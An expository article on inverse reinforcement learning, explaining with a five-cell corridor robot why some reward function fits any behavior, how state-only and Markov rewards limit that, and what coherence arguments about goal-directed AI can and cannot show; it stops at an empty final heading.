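# Why some reward function fits any behavior, and what a perfect fit to observed behavior can show

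## Behavior, rewards and two ways to explain what a system does

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what a system is trying to achieve from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function, which scores each situation and action, and an algorithm searches for behavior that earns a high total. In the inverse problem, an observer sees the behavior and tries to recover the reward function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the problem, which is older than its name, to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover its cost function, and to economists in the 1970s who tried to determine utility functions from observations.

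Suppose a robot in a corridor always moves right. It may be heading for something, such as a charger at the right-hand end, or it may just move right, as a marble rolls down a slope. Both descriptions predict the same moves as long as the corridor stays as it is, but they predict different moves if someone carries the charger to the other end. For any behavior, someone can write down a reward function that the behavior maximizes, so finding a goal that fits the robot can't, on its own, be much of a discovery.

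### States, actions and values

Researchers usually set the problem in a Markov decision process, a model of an environment that changes step by step in response to actions. It has states $s$ (the possible situations), actions $a$, and transition probabilities $T(s'\mid s,a)$, the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the current state and action. A discount $\gamma$, a number at least 0 and less than 1, multiplies the value of a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now by $\gamma^t$.

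A reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to each state-action pair. In this formalism, a goal is just a reward function. Saying that a machine has a goal therefore implies nothing about its beliefs or feelings, or about anything written inside it.

A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value in a state is the total discounted reward that it earns on average from there:

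$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right].$$

An optimal policy has a value at least as high as any other policy's in every state. To find one, it helps to value single actions. Write $V^*$ for the optimal value, and let

$$Q^*(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')$$

be the reward for taking $a$ now and behaving optimally afterwards. Then $V^*(s)=\max_a Q^*(s,a)$, which is Bellman's equation. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey that brings the economists' and the computer scientists' versions of the problem together, note that the equation has exactly one solution. That is handy, because anyone who guesses a set of values and finds that they satisfy it has found the optimal ones.

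The robot's corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from the left, with a wall at each end and a charger in cell 5. The robot has two actions, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The discount is 0.9. The reward is 1 for each move that ends in cell 5 (including a push against the right-hand wall from cell 5) and 0 for every other move.

A robot that always moves right earns 1 at every step once it is in cell 5, so its value there is $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=1/(1-0.9)=10$. From cell 4 it earns 1 on arrival plus the value of cell 5 discounted by one step, which gives $1+0.9\times10=10$. From cell 3 the first move earns nothing, so the value is $0.9\times10=9$. The same calculation gives 8.1 for cell 2 and 7.29 for cell 1. The table compares these values with those of a robot that moves left once and then keeps right.

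| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right, then keep right | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Move left once, then keep right | 6.561 | 6.561 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 |

Right has a higher value than left in every column, so the upper row satisfies Bellman's equation and "always right" is optimal. It is the only optimal policy, because any policy that gives left a positive probability in some cell loses part of the difference between the two values in that column, and later moves cannot make up the loss.

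### From a reward to a policy

Real behavior is rarely so clean. Cao and colleagues point out that in a process like this one some optimal policy always does without randomness, whereas people and animals in the same situation do different things on different days. The standard repair is to suppose that the system is soft-optimal, meaning that it chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their long-run value:

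$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\lambda\big)}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how random the choice is. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the system comes closer to always choosing the best action, and as $\lambda$ grows, the probabilities of all the actions get closer to equal.

The formula has more than one justification. Cao and colleagues derive it by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward, equal to $\lambda$ times the entropy of the policy, so $Q$ must also include future bonuses. Rawat and Rust explain that economists derive the same probabilities by assuming that a person always picks the best action but responds to something the observer can't see. A third approach keeps the plain $Q^*$ and treats departures from the best action as mistakes. Knowing the formula for the choices is therefore not enough to tell whether the chooser ever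 makes mistakes.

With the plain $Q^*$ and $\lambda=1$, a soft-optimal robot in the corridor moves right with probability 0.67 in cell 1, 0.82 in cell 2, 0.85 in cell 3, 0.87 in cell 4 and 0.73 in cell 5. It strays most often in cell 1, where the $Q^*$ of a wrong move is only 0.729 below that of moving right, and least often in cell 4, where it is 1.9 below.

Optimal and soft-optimal choice both turn a reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call any function $p$ that does this a planner, written $p(R)=\pi$. The planner contains "all the rationality, irrationality, and biases" of the system. Their planners return policies without randomness, but a planner can also return probabilities. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats soft-optimal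 choice, which it calls Boltzmann-rational, as a function of this kind.

The same reward can produce quite different behavior depending on the planner. A robot that has the charger reward but looks only one move ahead will move right in cells 4 and 5, since that earns 1 at once. In cells 1 to 3, neither action earns anything immediately, so the robot has no reason to prefer one and may move back and forth at the left end for a long time. An observer who assumed good planning would conclude that the robot places little value on reaching the charger.

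### Recovering a reward and copying behavior

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the inverse problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. The obvious alternative is to copy the behavior without inferring a reward, which roboticists call behavior cloning. They collect pairs of situations and actions from an expert, then train a model to predict the action from the situation, as they would train one to label photographs.

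Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, compare behavioral cloning with inverse reinforcement learning using the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly and can learn from an expert's routes. Cloning teaches the robot to turn right at a particular intersection, and may fail at intersections the expert never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what the expert's routes have in common, perhaps higher speed limits or fewer stop signs, and the robot can then plan its own routes with the same features. Rawat and Rust describe the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning they know of, which fitted a 360-million-parameter model of route preferences to 110 million Google Maps trips. Its recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

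Economists make the same distinction between "reduced-form" models, which summarize behavior, and "structural" models, which try to recover the preferences behind it. Structural models are appealing because they can predict behavior when conditions change. A copy of the corridor robot's behavior is a list that assigns "right" to each of five cells, so it doesn't cover a sixth. An engineer who starts from a reward for reaching the charger can compute what the robot should do in a corridor of any length.

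That advantage depends on recovering the right reward. Gammelli and colleagues call the inverse problem ill-posed because several reward functions may lead to the same optimal policy. Which one the engineer picks makes no difference in the old corridor but may matter in a new one.

### Goal models and policy models

Copying and reward recovery are engineering methods, but each corresponds to a way of explaining behavior. Reward recovery matches a goal model, which explains behavior by a reward function and a planner, while copying matches a policy model, which gives the action probabilities directly, without reference to a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) formalized the choice between such explanations in *Agents and Devices*. They describe a "device" by a mapping from inputs to outputs and an "agent" by the function it optimizes. They took the idea from the philosopher Dennett, who distinguished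 explaining a thing by its physics from explaining it by beliefs and desires.

Their examples show why people don't find the two explanations equally natural for every system. Someone could hold that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo can play well by reacting to the board without any search, but a mechanical description of it is mostly an enormous list of weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. For a thermostat, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature close to the setting". The corridor robot seems similar, since "move right in every cell" and "get to the charger and stay there" take about the same number of words.

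Since every physical system admits both descriptions, as Orseau and colleagues accept, the fact that one of them is available settles nothing. Their question is how much sense each description makes to an observer with given background knowledge, and to answer it they need a measure of how well a model accounts for what the observer saw. The usual measure is the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the data. For a record of states and actions it is the product

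$$L=\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

A full calculation would also multiply by the probabilities of the state changes, but these are the same for two models that agree about how the corridor works, so we can leave them out when comparing the models.

A robot that always moves right soon reaches cell 5 and stays there, so an observer has to keep moving it back to see what it does in other cells. Suppose the observer places it in each of the five cells four times and records one move each time, and all 20 moves go right. The likelihood of this record is 1 under the rule "always move right" and $0.5^{20}$, about one in a million, under a model that chooses each move by a coin flip.

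Now suppose one of the 20 moves goes left. The likelihood of the strict rule drops to zero, even though it fits the other 19. For this reason, almost nobody fits strict rules to real data, and a policy model usually includes some noise. A noisy policy follows a fixed rule with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and departs from it at random with probability $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the record has a likelihood of $0.05\times0.95^{19}$, or about 0.019. Goal models can have noise too. Orseau and colleagues include the same sort of random departures in both their agents and their devices.

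The 5 percent in that calculation is the share of the 20 recorded moves that went left, and it is the value of $\varepsilon$ that makes those moves most probable. In-sample fit is how well a model accounts for the same data used to tune its free parts. In the noisy policy, the free part is $\varepsilon$, along with the choice of rule if the observer also made that after seeing the moves. A goal model for the corridor has up to ten free reward numbers (two actions in each of five cells), plus whatever is adjustable in the planner. A high in-sample fit therefore reflects both the system and how much the model could be tuned.

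### Three questions about a reward that fits

More data removes some of the uncertainty. If the observer keeps returning the robot to every cell, the frequencies of left and right approach the policy's probabilities. Theorists therefore tend to assume the observer knows the policy perfectly and ask what is still unknown. Even then, people who ask whether a policy reveals a goal can mean quite different things.

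The charger reward fits the corridor robot's behavior, since it makes "always right" optimal. But trivial rewards, which are constant or copied from the behavior, also fit unless someone rules them out, so showing that some reward function fits is easy.

More than one reward function can fit the same behavior, even when the observer takes the planner as given. For example, if the observer assumes that the robot chooses optimally, any reward function that would make an optimal chooser always move right fits. A reward of 2 for reaching the charger is one of them, because it doubles every value in the table and changes no choice. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and treated it as a key issue for all their algorithms. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes it as partial identifiability, where the data narrow the reward down to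 a set of functions but not to a single one. How much this matters depends on the purpose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that someone who only wants to compute an optimal policy can use any reward that has the same optimal policies as the true one.

When both the reward and the planner are unknown, the same behavior can have more than one explanation. The robot might move right because its reward is for reaching the charger and it plans well, or because its reward is for reaching something at the left-hand end and it plans badly. Armstrong and Mindermann count any planner $p$ and reward $R$ with $p(R)=\pi$ as a possible explanation of the policy $\pi$. They consider this ambiguity worse than the one about optimal agents, because watching the system in many more environments might not remove it.

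Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. For example, a researcher might prove that if a system is soft-optimal, only one reward function, up to a constant, explains its policies in several environments. The researcher might still have no reason to think that the system is soft-optimal.

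## Rewards that make any behavior optimal, and limits that exclude them

Every policy in every Markov decision process is optimal under some trivial reward function, such as one that is constant or one that rewards only the actions the policy takes. The claim that a system maximizes a reward can therefore be wrong only if trivial rewards are excluded, for instance by limiting what the reward may depend on. Such limits differ a lot in how much they exclude.

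### The zero reward

If $R(s,a)=0$ for every state and action, every policy has value zero in every state, so every policy is optimal. Any other constant reward also makes every policy optimal. For example, if every step gives a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the corridor robot has a value of 10 in every cell whether it moves right, moves left or flips a coin.

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterizes the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Ng and Russell begin with rewards $R(s)$ that depend on the state alone, and they label the actions so that the policy takes $a_1$ in every state. Let $P_a$ be the matrix whose row for state $s$ lists the probabilities of the next states after action $a$. The values of the policy satisfy $V=R+\gamma P_{a_1}V$, which gives $V=(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$. The policy is optimal exactly when

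$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every other action }a,$$

where the inequality has to hold in every row, that is, in every state.

Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition from Bellman's equation. A policy is optimal if taking a different action once, then returning to the policy, would never improve on it. Since the reward depends only on the state, the current reward is the same for all actions and drops out of the comparison. For a discount above zero, the states that the policy's action $a_1$ leads to must therefore have at least as high an average value as those that any other action $a$ leads to.

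For the corridor robot, this means that the cell a right move leads to must be worth at least as much as the cell a left move leads to. As a function of the state, the charger reward is 1 for each step that begins in cell 5. Under "always right", the five cells are then worth 6.561, 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. The value of the cell reached by moving right minus the value of the cell reached by moving left is 0.729 in cell 1, 1.539 in cell 2, 1.71 in cell 3, 1.9 in cell 4 and 1 in cell 5. These differences are all positive, so the condition holds strictly. Under a constant reward all five differences are zero, and the condition still holds because it doesn't require a positive difference.

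Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the zero reward degenerate because it makes every policy optimal, not just the observed one. They separate problems in which some reward makes the observed policy strictly optimal, meaning better than every alternative in every state, from problems in which it can at best tie. They also describe a third kind, in which no nonzero reward makes the observed policy optimal, but they overlook constant rewards. With a discount below 1, a reward of 1 everywhere makes every policy optimal, so no problem is of the third kind.

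Ng and Russell wanted their algorithms to return something more useful than zero. They proposed picking the reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from other policies. As Komanduru and Honorio set it out, the resulting program chooses $R$ to maximize

$$\sum_{s}\;\min_{a\neq a_1}\Big[(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\Big](s)\;-\;\kappa\sum_s |R(s)|,$$

subject to the optimality condition and to a bound $|R(s)|\le R_{\max}$. The first sum adds up the policy's margin over the next-best action in each state. The second is a penalty, with a weight $\kappa$ that the engineer picks, and it favors rewards that are zero in most states. Without the bound the program could increase the margins forever by multiplying the reward by larger and larger numbers.

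The corridor is small enough to solve by hand. Most terms in the sum of the margins cancel, which leaves $2\,(V(5)-V(1))$. In terms of the rewards that is

$$6.878\,R(5)-2\,R(1)-1.8\,R(2)-1.62\,R(3)-1.458\,R(4).$$

Let the bound be 1. If $\kappa$ is between 2 and 6.878, a reward in cell 5 adds more to the margins than to the penalty, while the reverse is true for any other cell. The program therefore returns 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere, which is the charger reward. If $\kappa$ is below 1.458, it returns 1 in cell 5 and −1 in the other four. If $\kappa$ is above 6.878, it returns the degenerate solution, with zero reward everywhere.

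The robot's moves are the same throughout, and only the engineer's penalty has changed. Komanduru and Honorio describe the margin and the penalty as choices that Ng and Russell made to get a unique solution. Those choices are reasonable for an engineer who needs some reward to plan with. But the resulting reward isn't evidence that the robot is trying to reach the charger, since the program would return the same reward for a machine wired to move right.

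Their own method requires a margin of at least 1 in every state, which excludes the zero reward, and then picks the reward with the smallest total size. It has a solution only if some reward makes the policy strictly optimal. They also calculate how many observations of the environment the method needs when the engineer has to estimate the transition probabilities. For $n$ states and $k$ actions, the number grows roughly as $n^2\log(nk)/\beta^2$, where $\beta$ is the largest margin that a reward of total size 1 can achieve in every state and against every other action. The number grows without limit as $\beta$ approaches zero.

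When the observer has only a finite set of recorded paths instead of the whole policy, Ng and Russell also prefer some of the rewards that fit over others.

### A reward copied from the policy

The zero reward fits every policy equally. A critic could reasonably ask for a reward that makes the observed policy optimal and no other. That is also easy to supply. For a policy $\pi$ without randomness, set

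$$R_\pi(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(s),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$. The policy $\pi$ earns 1 at every step from every state, so it reaches this maximum and is optimal. Any other policy gives, in some state $s$, a probability $p>0$ to an action other than $\pi(s)$. Starting from $s$, it earns on average at most $1-p$ on the first step and at most 1 on each later step. Its value in $s$ is therefore at most $1/(1-\gamma)-p$, so $\pi$ is the only optimal policy.

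For the robot that always moves right, this reward is 1 for every right move. Always moving right therefore has value 10 in every cell. A robot that moves left once and moves right forever after gets $0+0.9\times10=9$, so a wrong move lowers the value by exactly 1 in any cell.

A different robot moves right in cells 1, 3 and 5 and left in cells 2 and 4. Depending on where it starts, it shuttles between cells 1 and 2, shuttles between cells 3 and 4, or pushes against the right-hand wall. The reward copied from its policy gives it a value of 10 in every cell as well, and a wrong move again lowers that value by 1. The calculation doesn't depend on where the moves lead. If an engineer swapped the robot's motor wires, so that "left" took it right, the copied reward would still make the same policy the only optimal one.

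Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove a version of this that also covers policies that choose some actions at random. Proposition 3 states that for any policy in any environment, some reward function makes that policy optimal. The proof, in the appendix, assigns a reward of 0 to every action the policy sometimes takes in the current state and −1 to every other action. No policy can earn a total above 0, and this one earns exactly 0, so it is optimal.

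Skalse and colleagues add that if the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one. That holds if we judge optimality in every state, as here, but it can fail if we look only at the value from a starting point. For example, a robot that starts in cell 3 and always moves right never enters cells 1 and 2, so a robot that differs only in moving left in those cells earns just as much.

If a policy chooses among actions at random, the construction also makes every other policy that uses only those actions optimal, whatever the proportions. Suppose the robot moves right with probability 0.95 and left with probability 0.05 in every cell. Because it sometimes takes each action, the construction assigns 0 to both, and the reward is zero everywhere.

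No reward $R(s,a)$ can make a randomized policy the only optimal one. If a policy that sometimes moves right and sometimes left in a cell is optimal, both moves must have the highest available value there, because otherwise dropping the worse one would improve the policy. Always moving right is then also optimal, and so is always moving left. Ordinary optimization therefore can't fully explain noisy behavior, because the reward doesn't determine how often the policy makes each move. A goal-based model of the 95 percent robot needs a planner that makes mistakes or gives weight to randomness, such as soft-optimal choice, and many different rewards then fit the same probabilities.

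### Rewards that depend only on the state

The copied reward depends on the action. Perhaps a goal should be about where the system ends up, so the reward should depend only on the situation. That restriction excludes some behavior.

Join the ends of the corridor so that cell 5 is next to cell 1, and the robot can go round. Suppose it always moves clockwise, from 1 to 2 and so on up to 5, then back to 1. For this to be the only optimal policy under a reward $R(s)$, the next cell clockwise has to be worth strictly more than the next cell counterclockwise, wherever the robot is. In cell 4 that means $V(5)>V(3)$, and in cell 2 it means $V(3)>V(1)$. Going on through cells 5, 3 and 1, we get

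$$V(5)>V(3)>V(1)>V(4)>V(2)>V(5),$$

and no number is greater than itself. So no reward that depends on the state alone makes "always clockwise" the unique optimum. The reason is easy to see with a charger. A robot that wanted to reach cell 5 and found itself in cell 1 would go back one step, not forward four.

The same argument works for any ring of three or more cells. The condition $V(s+1)>V(s-1)$ must hold in every cell, so each value must exceed the value two cells back. But moving around the ring in steps of two always leads back to the starting cell, whose value would then have to exceed itself.

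Suppose we require only that "always clockwise" be optimal, perhaps along with other policies. The inequalities then become "at least as great", and a closed loop of them forces all the values in it to be equal. With an odd number of cells, steps of two reach every cell in the ring, so all the values are equal. Since $R(s)=V(s)-\gamma V(s+1)$, all the rewards are equal too. Only constant rewards make the policy optimal, and they make every other policy optimal as well. With an even number of cells, steps of two reach only every other cell, so the reward can alternate between two numbers. But every move, in either direction, takes the robot from one kind of cell to the other, so every policy still earns the same.

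A state-only reward thus can't make circling clockwise forever the only optimal behavior, though a reward for clockwise moves can. But if the engineer defines the state as the robot's cell and the direction of its last move, a reward of 1 whenever the last move was clockwise depends on the state alone, and "always clockwise" is its only optimum. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state therefore rules out behaviors only if someone decides what the state includes before choosing the reward.

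How much does it exclude? In a five-cell world with two actions there are $2^5=32$ deterministic policies. A state-only reward can produce any list of five values we like, because for a given policy we can set $R(s)=V(s)-\gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next cell under that policy. Making the policy the only optimum thus comes down to finding five numbers that satisfy five comparisons, and this fails only if the comparisons run in a loop. On the ring they do so for two policies, "always clockwise" and "always counterclockwise". In the corridor they do so for the shuttling robot, where

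$$V(5)>V(4)>V(2)>V(1)>V(3)>V(5),$$

and for its mirror image. For the corridor, the counts under different limits are as follows.

| Rewards allowed in the five-cell corridor | Policies, out of 32, that some allowed reward makes the only optimum |
|---|---|
| Any function of cell and action | 32 |
| Any function of the cell | 30 |
| 1 in a single cell, 0 in the others | 2 |
| The same number everywhere | 0 |

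The two policies in the third row are "always right" and "always left". When the charger is in a middle cell, the robot can't stay there, and it does equally well leaving to the left or the right.

The claim that this robot maximizes some function of its position therefore does rule out some behavior, but only two policies in 32, far fewer than the claim that it heads for one particular cell. The number of policies ruled out also depends on the shape of the world. On a ring of six cells, the comparisons form two separate loops of three, and state-only rewards can single out only 36 of the 64 policies.

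### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

All these rewards are Markov, meaning that they depend only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. This is consistent with the copied reward expressing any deterministic policy, because those tasks require more than a single best policy.

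"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" describes a designer, Alice, who wants to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through rewards. Her task may be a set of acceptable policies, which she considers equally good and better than all others. It may instead be a ranking of policies or of the paths Bob could take. The paper shows that each of these three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward can convey in some environments.

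Their simplest interesting example has two states and two actions, and Alice accepts only the two policies that take different actions in the two states. If both policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state. A policy that takes the same action in both states is therefore also optimal, although Alice wanted to exclude it.

In another of their examples, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A reward that made "always north", "always east", "always south" and "always west" all optimal would make every move optimal in every cell, so paths that change direction would be optimal too. Similarly, in the corridor, a reward function can make either "always right" or "always left" the only optimal policy, but if it makes both optimal, it makes all 32 policies optimal.

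The theorem is about which policies a reward can group together, while the constructions only have to make one policy optimal. Abel and colleagues give one example with a single acceptable policy, which specifies an action for a state that Bob never reaches. They judge policies only by their value from the starting state, so no reward can separate this policy from one that differs only in the unreached state. The policy is still optimal, and if policies are judged in every state, the copied reward makes it the only optimal one.

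In some cases, a reward function can separate the acceptable policies from the rest only if the acceptable ones may differ somewhat in value. Suppose that in the two-state environment Alice accepts every policy except the one that takes the second action in both states. Any reward function that gives the three acceptable policies exactly equal value gives the fourth that value too. But if the second action always earns a little less than the first, all three have higher value than the fourth. This is enough if Alice doesn't mind that one of the three is best.

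Rankings are more demanding still. Skalse and colleagues worked through an environment with two states, 0 and 1, where each action sends the system to the state of the same number, the starting state is random and the discount is 0.5. It has four deterministic policies, which could in principle stand in 24 orders without ties. Reward functions can produce 12 of them. A short calculation shows what constrains the order. Write $J_{ij}$ for the value of taking action $i$ in state 0 and action $j$ in state 1, averaged over the two starting states. For every reward function,

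$$\tfrac12\,(J_{00}+J_{11})=\tfrac34\,J_{01}+\tfrac14\,J_{10}.$$

So the policies "always go to 0" and "always go to 1" can't both be better than "stay where you are" and "keep switching". Half of all possible orders of preference among these policies would refute the claim that a reward captures a system's whole order, whereas no choice of best policy would refute the claim that a reward captures the best policy alone.

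To find out how common the failures are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly with four states and three actions, and checked whether any reward expressed each set. In nearly all settings, rewards could not express every set, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The check uses an efficient algorithm that compares each acceptable policy with the policies that differ from it in a single action. It then finds a reward that gives all the acceptable policies the same value and puts them above these neighbors, or reports that no such reward exists.

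Abel and colleagues also used the method to build a reward from two very cautious policies in a small grid with a fire in it, where the robot sometimes slips sideways. With this reward, a standard learning algorithm quickly learned one of the two policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, the algorithm learned slightly different behavior. They weren't surprised by the speed, given how much knowledge the list of acceptable policies contained. Their reward resembles the copied one in that a designer can compute it only after deciding how the robot should behave.

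Abel and colleagues prove that a task can be expressible by some reward in each of several environments even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. This can't happen if the task is one fixed deterministic policy with the same states and actions everywhere, because a reward for taking the policy's action in each state doesn't depend on where actions lead, so the same reward works in every environment. Requiring one reward across environments therefore constrains an explanation only if the system's behavior changes with the environment, or if the explanation has to cover more than the best policy.

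*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that Abel and colleagues give only a counterexample for each type of task, not a general condition for when a reward exists. It derives such conditions for three narrower classes, including tasks with several objectives and tasks in which the designer cares about risk. These are limits on what a designer can specify with a Markov reward, and none of them prevents an observer from finding a reward that fits a policy already observed.

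### Coherence arguments and utilities over histories

The tasks that Markov rewards cannot express become easy to express if the reward can depend on the past. If the robot's memory counts as part of its state, "keep moving in whichever direction you moved first" is a single policy, and a reward for repeating the last move expresses it. In the most general case, the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. Skalse and colleagues credit Leike and colleagues with showing in 2018 that such rewards can make any desired behavior optimal.

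The copied reward can also be extended to whole histories. A utility function over histories assigns a number to each complete course of events. Here, the function assigns 1 to a history if every action in it is the one the system's policy would choose after the events up to that point, and 0 otherwise. Any deterministic policy is then certain to score 1 on the function built from it.

This matters for a dispute among AI safety researchers over what they call coherence arguments. If a collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a euro for each exchange that gets her a stamp she prefers, a dealer can take three euros from her and leave her with the stamp she started with, as many times as he likes. Arguments of this type suggest that a system that avoids such losses must choose as if it were maximizing a utility function. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is an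 exact version. If choices between gambles satisfy certain consistency axioms, they maximize the expected value of some utility function. Some researchers have taken results like these to show that capable AI systems will pursue goals.

Skeptics object that the theorem doesn't restrict what the utility function can depend on. If it can depend on whole histories, the collector who paid three euros to go round the circle made no mistake, because her choices maximize a utility function that assigns 1 to histories in which she does this and 0 to all others. A robot that twitches pointlessly all day also maximizes some utility function. If every possible behavior maximizes expected utility, then the fact that a system does so can't imply that it makes plans, acquires resources or cares about the future.

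The skeptics are right about the mathematics, and most of the replies accept it. One reply is that the theorem describes how a system that already cares about outcomes, and pursues them competently, will deal with uncertainty, and that nobody needed it to prove that a system has goals. On this reading the theorem is useful and the objection doesn't apply, but we then need a separate reason to think that the system cares about outcomes.

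That reason might come from how engineers build these systems. If training scores an AI system by results, a version that wastes effort going in circles scores lower than one that doesn't, and training will tend to remove it. A utility function that values circling for its own sake is mathematically possible but would be unlikely to survive. This may well be a good argument for expecting goals, but it is an argument about training, and its strength depends on what the training rewards.

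Another proposal is to restrict the utility function to states of the world, so that utility depends only on the current state and not on how it came about. As the ring example shows, this excludes some behavior, but it also excludes many aims that people plainly have, such as seeing every room of a museum once or keeping a promise, because these depend on the past. A utility function over histories can represent these aims, but some such function fits any behavior.

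Simplicity can help us choose between reward functions, but it works less well when the behavior is itself simple. We could say that a system has a goal only if it maximizes a utility function that is short to write down, perhaps shorter than a description of the behavior. That excludes the typical copied reward, which repeats a policy entry by entry. But "one point for each twitch" and "one point for each move to the right" are both short utility functions, even though they are copied from the behavior they are meant to explain.

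A more modest defense is that a system may face pressure to become coherent. If a system has conflicting aims, and can notice the conflict and change itself, it would do better by its own standards to remove the conflict. Over time it might come to act more and more like a maximizer of one utility function, even if it isn't coherent today. But this argument requires two things that the theorem doesn't establish: that some part of the system already cares about outcomes, and that this part prevails when it conflicts with the rest.

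Even the skeptics concede that the claim that a system maximizes a utility over histories is not empty once we specify everything the system would do, including in situations that never arise. Suppose there are three complete histories, and we know which one the system would choose from each pair. There are three pairs, and so eight possible patterns of choice. A utility function can represent the six patterns that match a ranking of the histories, but not the two that are circular, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. With five histories there are ten pairs and 1,024 patterns, of which only 120 match a ranking.

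A single run of behavior almost never contains such a pattern. When the dealer offers the collector her second exchange, she has already made the first, so she is now choosing between different histories. To detect a real circle, an observer has to offer each pair from the same starting point, with the same two histories as the possible results. An observer who can reset the system between trials, like the observer of the corridor robot, can do this. Even then, a circle rules out a utility function only if the function may not depend on which alternatives were offered. Otherwise, each choice belongs to a different history, and even circular patterns can maximize the function.

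## How many different rewards lie behind one policy

Suppose an observer knows everything about the corridor robot except its reward. This includes its discount, its randomness $\lambda$, its whole policy and the fact that it is soft-optimal. The zero reward now fits only a robot that goes left and right equally often, because a soft-optimal robot with nothing to gain chooses evenly. But infinitely many other rewards still fit the robot's policy, and Cao and colleagues give a formula for all of them.

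### A formula for every reward that fits

With the bonus for randomness in their version of soft-optimal choice, the value of a state is

$$V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big),\qquad Q(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The probability of an action is then $\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/\lambda\big)$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

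The observer can read the first term off the policy, but not $V$, which depends on the unknown reward. Perhaps the policy at least rules out some values of $V$. It doesn't. Assign any number $v(s)$ to each state, and define $R$ by the formula with $v$ in place of $V$. If later states are worth $v$, then $Q(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$. Putting this into the equation for the value of a state gives

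$$\lambda\log\sum_a\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)=v(s)+\lambda\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)=v(s),$$

since the probabilities add up to 1. So $v$ solves the equation for soft-optimal values. That equation has only one solution, so $v$ really is the value function for this reward, and $\pi$ is the soft-optimal policy. The argument needs $\pi$ to give every action some probability, because the logarithm of zero isn't a finite number.

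Suppose the robot moves right with probability 0.9 in cell 3, with $\lambda=1$ and a discount of 0.9. If $v$ is zero everywhere, the rewards in cell 3 are $\log 0.9=-0.105$ for right and $\log 0.1=-2.303$ for left. If $v(s)$ is instead the cell's number, $v(s)=s$, the reward for right is $-0.105+3-0.9\times4=-0.705$ and the reward for left is $-2.303+3-0.9\times2=-1.103$. The table also includes a third choice, $v(s)=2s$.

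| Values of the cells | Reward for right | Reward for left | $Q$ of right | $Q$ of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v(s)=0$ | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.105 | −2.303 |
| $v(s)=s$ | −0.705 | −1.103 | 2.895 | 0.697 |
| $v(s)=2s$ | −1.305 | 0.097 | 5.895 | 3.697 |

In every row the $Q$ of right is 2.197 above the $Q$ of left. Since $e^{2.197}=9$, right is nine times as likely as left, which gives the 0.9 probability we started from. In the last row the robot earns more immediate reward by moving left, but it still usually moves right because cell 4 is worth 8 and cell 2 is worth only 4. Cao and colleagues trace the whole ambiguity to the fact that the policy depends only on $Q$, the sum of the immediate reward and the value of what comes next.

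### Counting the unknowns

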